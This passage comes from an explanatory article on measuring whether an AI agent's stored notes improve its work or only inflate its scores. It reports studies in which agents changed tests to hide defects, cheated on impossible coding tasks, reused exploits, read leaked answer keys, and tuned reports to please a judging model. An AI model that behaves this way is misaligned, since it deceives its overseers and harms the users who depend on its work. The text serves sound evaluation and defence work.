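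By the same argument, repeated tasks belong in the test if they occur in real work, though it helps to report them separately. Suppose 5% of tickets continue an old case, and the store raises success by 60 points on those and by 4 points on new tickets. The overall gain is $0.05 \times 60 + 0.95 \times 4 = 6.8$ points, and 3 of those come from repeats. The measured gain would be 60 points on a benchmark made up entirely of repeats and 4 points on one with none.

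It is harder to know which tasks will arrive. In *MemTransfer* (2026), a simulated warehouse agent often did well from the starting point it had practised and much worse when conditions changed. Summaries held up better than other forms of memory when the starting point changed, but worse than several of them when the stored routes went out of date. Similarly, last month's tickets are a good sample of next month's only while the shop, its software and its customers stay much the same. If the company plans to open a second shop next year, the test should already include tickets from that shop, and if note A fails on them, that would count against sharing the note store.

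## Does a note improve the work or only the score?

Tests with new readers and new tasks still use the same scorer. Note B, the tip that reports opening with a table get marked complete, could pass every test so far without helping any customer.

### Grading the same work twice

To check for this, the manager needs an independent scorer to grade the same work again. Score inflation is the gain under the usual scorer minus the gain under the independent one:

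$$\text{inflation} = (J_{\text{with}} - J_{\text{without}}) - (V_{\text{with}} - V_{\text{without}}),$$

where $J$ is the average score from the usual scorer and $V$ the average from the independent one. Suppose the manager is comparing two stores. An experienced support worker grades the same reports as the judging model, without knowing which ones the agent wrote with notes:

| | Judging model | Support worker | Inflation |
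|---|---|---|---|
| Store 1 | 60% → 75% | 60% → 74% | 1 point |
| Store 2 | 60% → 75% | 60% → 61% | 14 points |

The judging model's scores are identical for the two stores, but only store 1 made the work much better.

The support worker has to grade reports from both arms. A stricter worker might mark 50% of the reports complete without store 2 and 51% with it. The inflation would still be 14 points, because a constant difference in strictness cancels out. If this worker graded only the reports written with store 2, the gap between 75% and 51% would look like 24 points of inflation.

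A random sample is usually enough. Suppose the worker grades both reports for each of 100 tickets and disagrees with the judging model on only 14 reports. All 14 were written with store 2, and the model passed them but the worker rejected them. The 95% interval for inflation is then roughly 7 to 21 points. Other disagreements would widen the interval, but 100 tickets should be enough to tell these two stores apart.

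*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a similar gap in a working system for reviewing contracts. An optimiser repeatedly rewrote the agent's instructions and kept the versions that scored best. Part of the score came from a judging model that compared the agent's explanations with those of human reviewers. The optimiser added a fixed preamble full of terms that the judge rewarded, and the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding faulty clauses didn't change. Explanations and precision are different parts of the work, so this isn't quite the comparison in the formula. The optimiser also rewrote instructions rather than notes, but the same judge could select notes in the same way.

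Held-out tasks don't solve this problem, because a phrase that raises a judging model's scores without improving the work would do so on new cases as much as on old ones. On Wahi's largest set of cases, one round of optimisation raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. Wahi takes the similar gains as evidence that the improvement generalises. But a judging model graded both sets, so such a phrase could also explain them, and 10.5 points is only two of the 19 cases.

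A difference in tasks can also be mistaken for score inflation. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) reports that a robot system's pass rate in training was still rising, to 15 of 24, while its score from a separate evaluator halved. The evaluator used sequences of skills that were not in the training set, so the gap could come from the tasks as well as the scoring. Isolating inflation requires both scorers to grade the same attempts.

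Even ratings from real customers can mislead. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) describe a service agent whose memory links refunds with high ratings, so it starts offering refunds that nobody requested. The ratings are genuine, but the refunds would lose the company money. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and feedback. In more than 60% of them, leading models of the time repeated an action that had scored well but harmed the user or someone else with a stake in the outcome. Because the researchers wrote the histories themselves, this result measures how readily models follow such a pattern, not how often real notes contain one. According to *TAME* (2026), the pattern can enter a memory store because many systems keep any strategy whose task score passes a threshold, including shortcuts as well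 as good methods.

### What makes a second scorer independent?

A second judging model would cost less than a support worker, but it might share the first one's preference for tables. Let each scorer's average be the true quality of the work plus an error, so that $J = q + b$ and $V = q + \nu$. The quality cancels out of the inflation formula, which leaves

$$\text{measured inflation} = \Delta b - \Delta \nu,$$

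where $\Delta$ is the change when the agent gets its notes. If the second judge rewards tables half as much as the first, its score for store 2 goes from 60% to 68%, and the measured inflation is 7 points instead of 14. If it rewards them equally, the measured inflation is zero.

Random mistakes have the opposite effect and make inflation look larger than it is. Suppose a second scorer has no preference for tables but gets one report in ten wrong. It passes 90% of good reports and 10% of bad ones, so it registers only 80% of any real change. Store 1's real gain of 14 points would appear as 11.2, and its inflation would appear as 3.8 points instead of 1. The second scorer therefore has to be accurate, and its errors have to be unrelated to the first scorer's.

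Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, measured both properties. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered factual questions and graded its own answers. The researchers then had several other checks grade the same answers:

| Second check | Correlation with the truth | Correlation of its errors with the agent's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.04 | +0.11 |
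| GPT-5.4-mini | +0.18 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.29 | +0.31 |
| Average of all three | +0.20 | +0.33 |
| Check against retrieved documents | +0.76 | +0.05 |

Using models from a different company did not make the scoring independent. Averaging the judges' scores didn't help either, because the errors of the two strongest judges had a correlation of 0.69, and averaging doesn't remove shared errors. When all three judges agreed, they were right only 21% of the time. The check against documents did much better, presumably because it used evidence from outside the models.

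Some of the correlation between errors comes from how error is measured. A scorer can only overrate a wrong answer or underrate a right one, so two scorers that make mistakes independently will still tend to err in the same direction on the same answer. A correlation of 0.3 is therefore weaker evidence of shared blind spots than it seems. The judges' low correlations with the truth are reason enough not to use them as the second scorer here.

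Two judges can also make the same mistake because they share an answer key or software. In one of Wahi's cases, an import error had labelled some faulty contracts as sound. When the agent correctly flagged missing tax clauses, the judge counted this as a mistake, as any judge using that answer key would have, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions.

In another case, the optimiser was tuning a judge's instructions and deleted the scoring rules. The judge's output became unreadable, so the software filled in a rating of 3 out of 5 for everything. The average distance from the reference ratings fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system picked the broken version as best. The second score avoids both problems if a person grades a sample from the original tickets and reports, without using the existing labels or scoring code.

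### When wrong answers enter the store with good grades

Grades have a further effect when the agent stores them with its notes, because later tasks can treat a highly graded answer as an example to follow. Asadolahi and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 graded 31% of its own wrong answers as right, GPT-5.4-mini 54% and GPT-5.4 41%. (The reference grading differed somewhat between models, so these figures don't rank them.)

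One possible repair is to have a verifier grade each stored answer again, and to move the stored grade part of the way towards the verifier's. If $b$ is the error in the stored grade, $\nu$ is the verifier's error and $\alpha$ is the size of the step, the new error is

$$b' = (1-\alpha)\,b + \alpha\,\nu.$$

If the verifier makes the same mistakes as the agent, then $\nu = b$ and so $b' = b$, whatever the step. If the error is only partly shared, some correction is possible, but less than if none were shared. Rescaling all the grades doesn't help either, since a right answer and a wrong one with the same grade would still have the same grade afterwards.

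The main experiment used 1,534 questions from BIRD, a benchmark in which a model has to write a database query that answers a question. For each question, the agent retrieved its four most similar past attempts with their grades, wrote a query, graded it and stored the result. A second version of the agent differed only in the stored grades. Its software marked an attempt as wrong if any of three things happened:

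- The query failed to run, or gave different results when run twice.
- It returned nothing although the question called for an answer.
- It searched for a name that did not appear in the question.

These checks don't use the correct answer. About 90% of the attempts they flagged were in fact wrong, compared with 46% of all attempts. The researchers ran the questions in two different orders:

| | First order | Second order | Average |
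|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 52.4% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| Self-graded memory | 53.8% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Corrected memory | 55.7% | 58.1% | 56.9% |

The benchmark runs the agent's query and a reference query and compares their results, so the agent's opinion of its own work doesn't affect the accuracy figures. Correcting the grades improved accuracy by 1.9 points in one order (95% interval 0.2 to 3.6) and 3.9 in the other (2.1 to 5.6). The benefit of self-graded memory over no memory is less certain, because the gains of 1.4 and 1.8 points in the two orders are about the size of the margin of error in the other comparison.

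The agent's own grades would have put its success rate at about 84% instead of the true 54%, because it passed 90% of its right answers and 76% of its wrong ones. But a lenient scorer doesn't necessarily inflate the *gain* from memory. If the agent were equally lenient without memory, it would have recorded about 83% there, and memory would have appeared to add only 0.2 points instead of 1.6. The notes inflate the gain only if they make the scorer more lenient, as a tip about tables would.

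Asadolahi and colleagues also argue that errors compound, because wrong attempts in memory cause new ones. The agent's error rate was 32% when none of the attempts it retrieved had been wrongly marked right, and 61% when all of them had. From the 32% rate, the researchers calculate that 28% of the attempts marked right would be wrong if earlier errors did not cause later ones, and 45% if they did. The observed share was 42%, which they take as support for compounding.

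But the agent without memory got 47.6% of the questions wrong. If the same lenient grader had marked that agent's answers, about 43% of the ones it passed would have been wrong, even without feedback. The 32% probably comes from easier questions, since questions that resemble each other tend to be hard for the same reasons. The paper finds the same pattern within each of three difficulty levels, which only partly rules out this explanation. Comparing corrected with uncorrected grades gives better evidence that bad grades do harm, because nothing else differed between the two agents.

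### Can a scorer's preference pass through the notes?

Replacing a biased scorer may not remove its influence if its preferences have already shaped the store. Liu (2026) tested this in *Memory Contagion* with 20 open-ended questions. An agent wrote four candidate answers to a question, and a scorer chose which one to store. A clean scorer filled one store, and a scorer that gave extra credit for length filled the other. A later agent answered questions with one of the two stores in its context.

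Liu compared the scores of the two sets of answers using the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which one set has to shift to match the other. With DeepSeek V4-Chat, the oldest of the three models, the distance was 13.18 (95% interval 9.05 to 21.10). It fell to 2.03 when a model summarised the stored answers first, probably because summaries are short however long the original is. With the two newer models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the distance was 0.00, although Liu ran the Claude test only once.

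Liu also tried a scorer that rewarded appeals to authority, such as "studies show". The distance was 0.00 in all 15 controlled runs. The paper's abstract gives 11.45 for this bias, but that value comes from a single exploratory run that Liu could not replicate.

The result for the older model is suggestive, but its size is hard to interpret. The stored answers differed very little, averaging 298 words in the biased store and 290 in the clean one. The paper defines scores on a scale from 0 to 1, so a distance of 13 must be in some other unit. Its other experiments give 6.82 and 9.7 for what looks like much the same comparison.

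The zeros are harder to explain, because free-form answers written with different notes in the context would normally differ at least slightly in length. Liu generated text at temperature 0, which makes a model's output nearly the same every time, so the four candidates may have been almost identical. Both scorers would then have stored the same answers, and the newer models would have had no biased store to read. This remains possible because the paper gives one figure for the difference in length between the stores, not one for each model, so it is too early to conclude that newer models are immune.

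Liu's measure also doesn't show whether the later answers got better or worse. If a preference for length does pass through a store, the longer answers might be more complete, and we would need the two-scorer comparison to find out.

### Notes that preserve an exploit

In the Wordle experiment from *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, once a model had used a planted flaw, it almost always used it again in later games. Its memory was the full transcript of the earlier games, not written notes. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* calls this behaviour addictive, but the transcript may not have caused it. The model may already have been inclined to look for exploits in the runs where it used one. An experimenter could test this by erasing the memory after the first exploit in a random half of the runs and seeing whether the model goes back to playing normally.

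The paper also reports a win rate that counts only games without an exploit. This is closer to a measure of real ability, but it may overstate that ability, because models used exploits more often on harder games, so the remaining games are probably easier. A fairer test would remove the flaw. If the store still raised the win rate then, it would contain something about how to play.

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with and without notes they wrote themselves. In ten practice sessions, the code was correct but its test was out of date, so the right repair was to update the test. The agents often wrote this down as a general procedure. In 50 later cases, a safeguard such as an access check was broken and its test was correct, so the right response was to leave the failing test alone and report the problem.

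In 82.3% of attempts with its notes, Claude Sonnet 5 changed the test so that it no longer caught the defect, compared with 3.2% without memory. The project's own tests then passed, so the usual scorer would record a success. The researchers detected the change by running each altered test against the broken code as an independent scorer. With raw transcripts of the same practice sessions, Sonnet 5 hid the defect in 0.8% of attempts, so for this model the harm came from how it had condensed the sessions into notes. But transcripts alone raised the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 11.0% to 44.7%.

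The same kind of notes also increased cheating on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the specification. Claude Opus 4.8 cheated in 29% of runs without notes and 74% with them. Sonnet 4.6's rate rose by only 4 points, and Claude Fable 5's rose from 18% to 19%. Liang and colleagues designed the practice sessions so that changing the test was always right, which would seldom be true in a real project. The experiment shows that an honest note can become steering content when the situation changes, even if its writer had no incentive to steer later work. It didn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

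Feedback from a separate model may reduce such behaviour. In *ANCHOR*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on tasks they generated themselves while a supervising model commented on each step, then tested them on the cases from Shao and colleagues. One model resisted the harmful shortcut in 30 of 41 cases (73.2%), compared with 18 (43.9%) when it had only a fixed set of written rules, and its coding and mathematics scores hardly changed. For four of the six models, the improvement was only one or two cases. The training changed the models' weights, so the result may not apply to agents that learn only through notes.

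### A test case that no honest agent can pass

On ImpossibleBench, any pass is a sign of cheating. A single impossible case in an ordinary test can also reveal cheating. Wahi calls it a canary case, after the decoy passwords that expose an intruder who uses them.

Wahi discovered by accident that saved answers could inflate an agent's score. One of 47 contract cases had a faulty answer key, which required the agent to report a single full stop as a serious violation. No sensible reading of the contract would lead to that answer, yet some agents gave it and scored 47 out of 47. They had found saved answers from earlier evaluations in their working files. Without access to those files, the same set-up scored 68.1%. Across six sets of cases, agents with access to saved answers scored 100% on each, while agents without access scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

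The support desk manager could add an invented ticket whose answer key requires a random reference number that appears nowhere in the order system. The agent couldn't plausibly guess this number, so if it turns up in a report, the answer key has leaked, either through the files or through the notes. The number is a clearer sign of a leak than a perfect total score, because an agent might use some leaked answers and still fail other tickets.

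Some systems, like the one at the simulated bank, show the agent the correct answer after a failed attempt. The agent could then honestly write the reference number in a note. If it passes the canary on a later attempt, it hasn't cheated, but the manager learns that the store is carrying answers between attempts.

An agent could evade a canary by deliberately failing the impossible case, though Wahi hasn't seen this happen. Canaries also detect leaked answers, not flattery, and note B would never lead an agent to produce the reference number. But if the judging model marks the canary complete because the report opens with a table, the manager has found a fault in the judge. Wahi's figures come from single runs with one family of models and mostly small sets of cases, but a gap between 68% and 100% is far larger than the one-case change Wahi typically saw when repeating a test.

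### A gain that both scorers confirm

Notes can raise the completion rate without inflating any grades or improving any work, because they can change which tickets the agent handles. Suppose the agent completes 40% of hard tickets and 90% of easy ones, with or without notes. If half its tickets are easy, its average is 65%. If a note about sending billing disputes to the phone line raises the easy share to 80%, the average becomes

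$$0.2 \times 0.4 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.80.$$

An independent scorer would confirm every one of these completions, so the measured inflation is zero. The extra 15 points come from the mix of tickets, which we can see by splitting the total gain:

$$S_1 - S_0 = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k^0\,(s_k^1 - s_k^0)}_{\text{effect on a fixed task set}} + \underbrace{\sum_k (w_k^1 - w_k^0)\,s_k^1}_{\text{effect of changed tasks}}.$$

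Here $w_k$ is the share of tickets of type $k$ and $s_k$ is the success rate on them. The index 0 marks the period without notes, and 1 marks the period with them. The success rates don't change, so the first term is zero. The second term is $-0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.15$, which is the whole gain.

An ablation on fixed tasks measures only the first term. A manager who saw no effect in the ablation but a 15-point rise at the desk might well conclude that customers had started asking easier questions.

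A randomised comparison of live task streams can catch the effect. The manager assigns each new customer at random to an agent with the store or to one without it, and keeps the customer there for all later contacts. The software records the type of problem from the customer's first message, before the agent can respond. With 200 customers in each group, the results might be:

| | Without notes | With notes |
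|---|---|---|
| Easy tickets handled | 100 | 100 |
| Hard tickets handled | 100 | 25 |
| Customers sent to the phone line | 0 | 75 |
| Tickets completed | 130 | 100 |
| Completed, as a share of tickets handled | 65% | 80% |
| Completed, as a share of all customers | 65% | 50% |

The two groups started with the same mix of problems, so the notes must have caused the missing hard tickets. The result depends on counting every customer in the group the manager assigned them to, including those the agent sent away. Counting only handled tickets would make the store look successful.

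Changing the mix isn't always bad. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that warns drivers of collisions. If it works, fewer collisions happen, so the system has changed its own inputs in the way its designers wanted. At the support desk, suppose a note tells the agent to include a tracking link in every reply, and this prevents 60 of the 100 easy tickets. The agent then completes 36 of the remaining 40 easy tickets and 40 of the 100 hard ones, so its completion rate falls from 65% to 54%. But 136 of the 200 customers now have no unsolved problem, compared with 130 before. The manager should therefore ask all the customers whether their problem is solved, including the 75 who called the phone line, since some of them may have got good help there.

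Randomising individual customers works only if the groups don't affect each other. If customers tell their friends that the chat agent won't deal with billing, fewer billing disputes will reach either group, and the comparison will understate the effect. The manager would then have to randomise whole shops or regions, which takes longer and gives fewer independent observations.

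## What do people find when they read the notes?

Notes are plain text, so a person can read them, though none of the tests so far require the manager to do so. A reader can notice things that a score doesn't show, such as a false rule or a tip about the judging model. To learn about the whole store this way, the manager has to decide which notes to read, what to compare them with and what to ask about each one.

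### Which notes to read

Suppose the support desk's store has grown to 3,000 notes, and the manager reads 300 of them at random without finding a bad one. If a share $p$ of the notes is bad, the chance of this result is about $(1-p)^{300}$, which falls to 5% at

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01.$$

The manager can therefore be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the notes are bad. (A handy approximation for this limit is 3 divided by the number of notes read.)

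There could still be about 30 bad notes, and even one could do a lot of damage. Suppose the agent reads 20 notes on every ticket, always including the same bad one. That note affects every customer, but a random sample of 300 has only a 10% chance of including it. The manager should use the retrieval log to draw a second sample, in which a note's chance of being picked is proportional to how often the agent reads it. The bad note accounts for 5% of all reads, so the probability that 100 draws miss it is only $0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$. If 300 such draws contain nothing bad, then bad notes make up at most about 1% of what the agent reads, which is usually more useful to know. The random sample is still needed to cover new notes and notes for rare tickets, which have few reads so far.

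### Tracing a note to its episode

A reader needs the log of ticket 4417 to see whether the refund went to the old card, because the text of note C doesn't show it. The store therefore has to record which episode each note came from, and this record is easy to lose. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at IBM that merges similar lessons into one note and counts how many lessons support it. An early version rebuilt each merged note's record from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped the rest, including the count. The software now checks that the counts still add up to the original number of lessons.

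Even with the right log, a note that explains why an attempt failed is probably much harder to check than one that states how many results a page shows. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 graduate students read long logs of failed attempts and looked for the step that caused each failure. When two of them read the same log, they chose the same step in only 40.3% of 310 comparisons, and in 38.1% their choices were more than 20 steps apart.

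A successful episode doesn't prove that its lesson is right either, since the agent may have been lucky. In an audit for *Hippo*, two people read 200 website attempts that the benchmark had accepted and judged whether each success was genuine or lucky. They agreed on 195 of them (κ = 0.95), so people can make this distinction reliably. The audit doesn't show how common lucky successes are, because the researchers chose equal numbers of attempts that a judging model had labeled genuine and lucky.

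### Four questions for two readers

Two people should read each note separately, next to its source log, and answer the same four questions. For the support desk's original notes, the answers might be:

| Question | A (next page) | B (tables) | C (ticket 4417) | D (check your work) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it true? | Yes | Yes, of this judge | Yes | It makes no claim |
| Is it clear when it applies? | Yes, to order searches | No | Yes, to one ticket | No |
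| Does it add anything new? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does it refer to the scorer? | No | Yes | No | No |

The readers should report how often they agreed, but a percentage alone can be misleading when bad notes are rare. Suppose each reader flags three notes out of 100, and only one of these is the same. They agree on 96 notes, but they would agree on about 94 by chance, so κ, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.31. It is most informative to publish all four counts: the notes both readers flagged, those each reader flagged alone, and those neither flagged.

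Careful reading takes a lot of time. For *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two professional annotators checked about 8,800 actions and claims in 20 research logs. They agreed well (κ = 0.83), but one pass took 25 to 50 hours. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), reviewers spent 8 to 12 minutes on each log from an industrial agent. At that speed, checking 300 notes against their logs would take each reader 40 to 60 hours.

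### Success labels on failed attempts

Hajimiri and colleagues, whose study found no average advantage for note-keeping web agents over a plain one, also compared the success and failure labels from ReasoningBank's judging model with the benchmark's own results. With Gemini 3 Flash, 52.9% of the notes labelled as successes on shopping tasks came from failed attempts. The share was 59.5% with GPT-5.4-mini.

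The judge also made the opposite mistake. Putting the two error rates side by side shows how little the labels meant:

| Shopping attempts that had actually succeeded | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Among those labelled successes | 47.1% | 40.5% |
| Among those labelled failures | 40.7% | 18.4% |

With Gemini, attempts labeled "success" were only slightly more likely to have succeeded. The label was more informative with GPT-5.4-mini, but most attempts labeled "success" had still failed.

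These are rates of wrong labels, and the share of wrong notes could be quite different, since an agent can write a true note about a website after a failed attempt or a false one after a success. But the labels determine how the system words its advice, so a wrong label can lead it to recommend a mistake.

Hajimiri and colleagues attribute the errors to the judge's incomplete input. The judge receives the agent's reasoning and final answer, and sometimes the last page, but none of the pages in between. If the agent reports a price, the judge can't check whether the agent ever opened the page that shows it. A better judge model would have the same problem, and including every page could make judging more expensive than the task itself.

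The two other systems had similar problems. About half of the shopping workflows that AWM stored came from failed attempts (49.5% and 52.3%), compared with 10.9% and 19.1% on the forum, where AWM did relatively well. One workflow for adding up past orders has the agent open the order history and send a summary, but it has no step for checking whether there are more pages to read, which is the purpose of note A. A person reading the function ASI stored for filling in refund requests would see in seconds that it always enters the complaint "It broke after just three days of use", whatever the customer's reason.

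### A popular rule that was wrong

Other mistakes are much harder to spot. Jayaram and colleagues at IBM found a faulty rule that many separate lessons supported. The rule was to keep requesting pages of results until one contained fewer items than the page limit, which works only if the agent knows the limit. The agent assumed 20, but the service returned 5 items by default, so the first page looked like the last. As a result, the agent failed a task it had solved without notes.

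The rule had a lot of support because the agent had drawn the same conclusion many times. In this system, the same model does the tasks, writes the lessons and merges them, so it can easily repeat a misunderstanding. The rule also looks sensible, so to catch the problem a reader has to work out what must be true for the advice to work and check that in the log. Note A happens to avoid the mistake because it tells the agent to continue until there is no next page.

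The researchers rewrote the rule by hand, telling the agent to set the page limit itself and keep requesting pages until one comes back empty. The agent then solved the task again, and its success rate on the hardest group of tasks rose from 66.7% to 73.0%. Judging from the published percentages, this group has 63 tasks, so the gain is four. Jayaram and colleagues treat differences of fewer than about five tasks as noise, since roughly 32 of 168 tasks changed outcome between identical runs. The wider gain could therefore be chance, although the explanation of the one failure is convincing.

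### Should a reader delete a bad note or correct it?

*Beyond Self-Reflection* reports an audit of notes from simulated retail customer service. Three people, who didn't know which method had produced each note, looked for notes that recommended something the agent had done wrong. The paper gives an example of such a note, from an agent that tries to pay for a booking change with a travel certificate, which the rules forbid. When the payment fails, the agent blames the order of its steps and writes a note advising itself to reorder them and try again.

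Such notes made up 22% of the store when an agent reflected on its own attempt, 16% with ReasoningBank, 11% with a version that compares four attempts, and 5% with the paper's own method, which has other models review each note. All the notes came from tasks with at least one failed attempt, so the rates in an ordinary store are probably lower. The comparison is hard to judge because the paper doesn't report how many notes were read or how often the readers agreed. With 100 notes per method, the difference between 11% and 5% could easily be due to chance.

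The researchers then chose new tasks on which the agent would normally retrieve one of the confirmed bad notes. With the note in place, the agent repeated the mistake in 50% of 60 runs and solved the task in 40%. Deleting the note reduced the mistake rate to 30% and raised the success rate to 55%. Correcting it instead brought the mistake rate down to 20% and the success rate up to 65%. The exact figures are uncertain because the number of separate tasks behind the 60 runs isn't given, but the order makes sense, since deletion only removes the bad advice, while correction also supplies the good advice the agent needed.

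Deleting the note may also not be enough, because its mistake can return. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how an agent follows a bad note and the log of that episode becomes the source of a new note with the same error. They found links between earlier and later notes that fit this account, though the links alone don't prove that one note caused the other. After correcting a note, the manager should therefore use the retrieval log to find the episodes in which the agent read it, and check the notes written from those episodes.

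### Can a model do the reading?

A model could read all 3,000 notes in an afternoon, using criteria like those *Beyond Self-Reflection* gives its reviewing models. They must reject a note by default and accept it only if the logs support it, it concerns a concrete pattern or fact, it would change how the agent handles similar tasks, and it doesn't repeat another note. They must also reject common sense and anything the agent's rules already cover.

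Note D would fail immediately, and note A would pass. Unfortunately, note B would probably pass too, because its advice is specific and changes what the agent does, and the logs support it if they include the judge's marks. The instructions contain no question about the scorer, so the manager would have to add one. They also put the agent's official rules and its old notes in the same field, where a model could mistake a bad note for a rule.

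The researchers compared these reviews with human verdicts on a set of proposed notes, 80% of which were correct. One reviewing model rejected 60% of the bad notes and the other rejected 68%. Requiring both to approve a note rejected 88% of the bad ones, but also rejected 18% of the correct ones. If the two models missed bad notes independently, $0.40 \times 0.32 = 12.8\%$ of the bad notes would get past both, and 12% did. This is encouraging because the judges Asadolahi and colleagues tested tended to make the same mistakes. One likely reason for the difference is that these reviewers could check each note against logs and rules instead of relying on prior assumptions.

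Without such a narrow task, models miss more. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026), Claude models looked for outdated statements in a personal collection of documents and rules that coding agents use every day. At least 93% of the problems they reported were real, but a single run with Claude Sonnet 5.5 found only about half of the 47 known ones. Even that is probably an overestimate, because an earlier model audit had found 22 of the 47. If an auditor misses half of the bad notes, finding none in a sample of 300 limits their share to 2% instead of 1%.

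Asking a model for an overall mark is less useful. In *SkillCenter* (2026), a large library of instruction files for agents, one model gave a mark of 4 to about 82% of the files it scored. In *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026), three models scored 145 such files, and the marks depended on which model did the scoring. Models also judge subtler errors less reliably. On about 225 logs in *Beyond Final Answers*, a judging model and human reviewers agreed at least moderately well about false facts and skipped procedures, but only slightly about faulty logic and wrong references.

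The manager can use both kinds of reader. A model checks every note against its log, and people read the notes it flags. People also read a random sample of the notes it passes, to estimate how much the model misses.

### Sensible notes that do nothing and odd ones that help

A reader can confirm that a note is true and well written without knowing whether the agent needs it. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed five past failures with and without the rule or automatic check added to prevent each one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 finished four of the five tasks, and in three of those four the failure didn't happen even without the fix. The lessons may have been valuable when they were new, and a newer model may not need them. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, kept overestimating how long its work would take even with a written rule about it. These tests used only three runs per condition, so they could miss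 occasional failures.

Readers may also undervalue notes that look too specific. Jayaram and colleagues first asked a model to condense 290 lessons into a small set of highly relevant rules. It produced twelve, which read well and raised DeepSeek-V3.2's success rate on AppWorld by 2.9 points. The fuller set of 191 notes raised it by 9.5 points, although 144 of them came from a single lesson each. A person tidying the notes would probably have deleted many of those 144. A weaker model, however, did best with about 29 selected notes.

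Readers also can't tell from a note's text how much its value varies between tasks. *SkillEval* (2026) measured the benefit of each instruction file, unchanged, on several tasks, and even one of the steadier files helped 7.4 points more on its best task than on its worst. *SkillCT* (2026), which assessed 4,098 public files, suggests that files with similar descriptions and structures can differ in how consistently they make agents behave.

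A reader can also miss a note's connection to the scorer. Note B is easy to flag because it mentions what gets marked complete. If the agent had written only "Open each report with a table", the note would look like ordinary style advice, and only the source log might show where the idea came from. More generally, *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) found that notes can carry influence that review misses.

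### What people think their notes did

Many people don't read their agent's notes at all. For *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 developers who regularly use coding agents. None maintained the notes continuously, and ten usually checked them only when something had gone wrong. One opened the list during the interview and found more than a thousand lines.

The researchers then had 132 people build two web applications with a coding agent over four sessions. One group's agent managed its notes automatically, and another group shared a plain text file with the agent. The third used MemoSync, which asks the user to approve new notes, marks the notes that the agent cites as it works, and reports afterwards whether it followed them. After each session, participants rated from 1 to 5 how far the agent had applied each note. A model rated the same thing from the finished code.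 (On a sample of 200 notes, two researchers agreed well with each other, with κ = 0.83, and the model matched their final verdict 97.5% of the time.)

The average gap between the two ratings was 0.42 with automatic notes, 0.38 with the text file and 0.19 with MemoSync. In all three groups, people overestimated about as much as they underestimated, so they weren't simply giving their notes too much credit. Although the group with the text file could read everything, it scored lowest on knowing what the agent had stored, at 76% compared with 87% for automatic notes and 94% for MemoSync.

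All three gaps are small for a five-point scale, partly because the agent applied nearly all the notes in every group, so someone who assumed it had followed every note would have been almost right. The gaps could be much larger in a store where the agent ignores most of the notes it reads.

The model's rating also doesn't measure how useful the notes were, because it counts a note as applied even if the agent would have written the same code without it. MemoSync's users built better applications, earning 59.8% of the available points compared with 47.7% and 51.1% in the other groups. But they were already ahead in the first session, when they had no notes from earlier sessions, so at least part of their advantage has another cause.

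## Should a note be tested before it is kept?

The tests so far examine notes already in the store. The software can also use the same measurements to screen new notes, trying out each one and storing it only if the results are good enough.

*When Self-Evolution Backfires* (2026) points out that deleting bad notes later can't fully replace testing them first, because newer notes can repeat their mistakes and existing stores don't record which ones do. The paper's system therefore hides each new note from the agent until it passes a format check, a comparison of results on held-out tasks with and without the note, and a review by a model. The system then tests notes together, because notes that are harmless alone can be harmful in combination.

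An agent that stores everything can perform worse than one that stores nothing. In *AdMem* (2026), an agent that kept procedures from its successes did worse than an agent without memory in seven of eight groups of tasks, though each configuration was run only once. In *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026), stricter criteria for admitting memories reduced cross-domain failures by 17.5 points, with no change in how the admitted memories were presented to the agent.

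### Turning a lesson into a hypothesis

Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, began with a diagnostic study of lessons that an agent wrote in its own words after each episode. They compared the agent with and without each lesson on four groups of cases:

- the original episode and slight variations of it
- nearby tasks where the lesson should help
- look-alike tasks where it should not apply
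- tasks the agent had already solved

Many lessons helped on nearby tasks but hurt performance on tasks that only looked similar. Broadly worded lessons did the most harm, both on these look-alikes and on tasks the agent could already solve. Errors also built up as the agent stored more lessons, especially when a lesson only had to improve the episode it came from to be kept. The study is exploratory and doesn't report how often these problems occurred.

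The support desk agent might conclude from ticket 4417 that a missing refund has gone to the customer's old card. This is right for some customers who have replaced a card. Replaying ticket 4417 would make the lesson look perfect, even though it is wrong for a customer whose bank is slow.

Tang and colleagues' method, Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution (FGSE), rewrites each lesson as a hypothesis with four parts. For the refund lesson, they might be:

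| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Precondition | A refund is missing and the customer replaced a card after the purchase |
| Behaviour change | Look up which card received the refund before replying |
| Expected effect | The reply names the card that received the refund |
| Verifier (the scorer) | A program compares the reply with the payment record |

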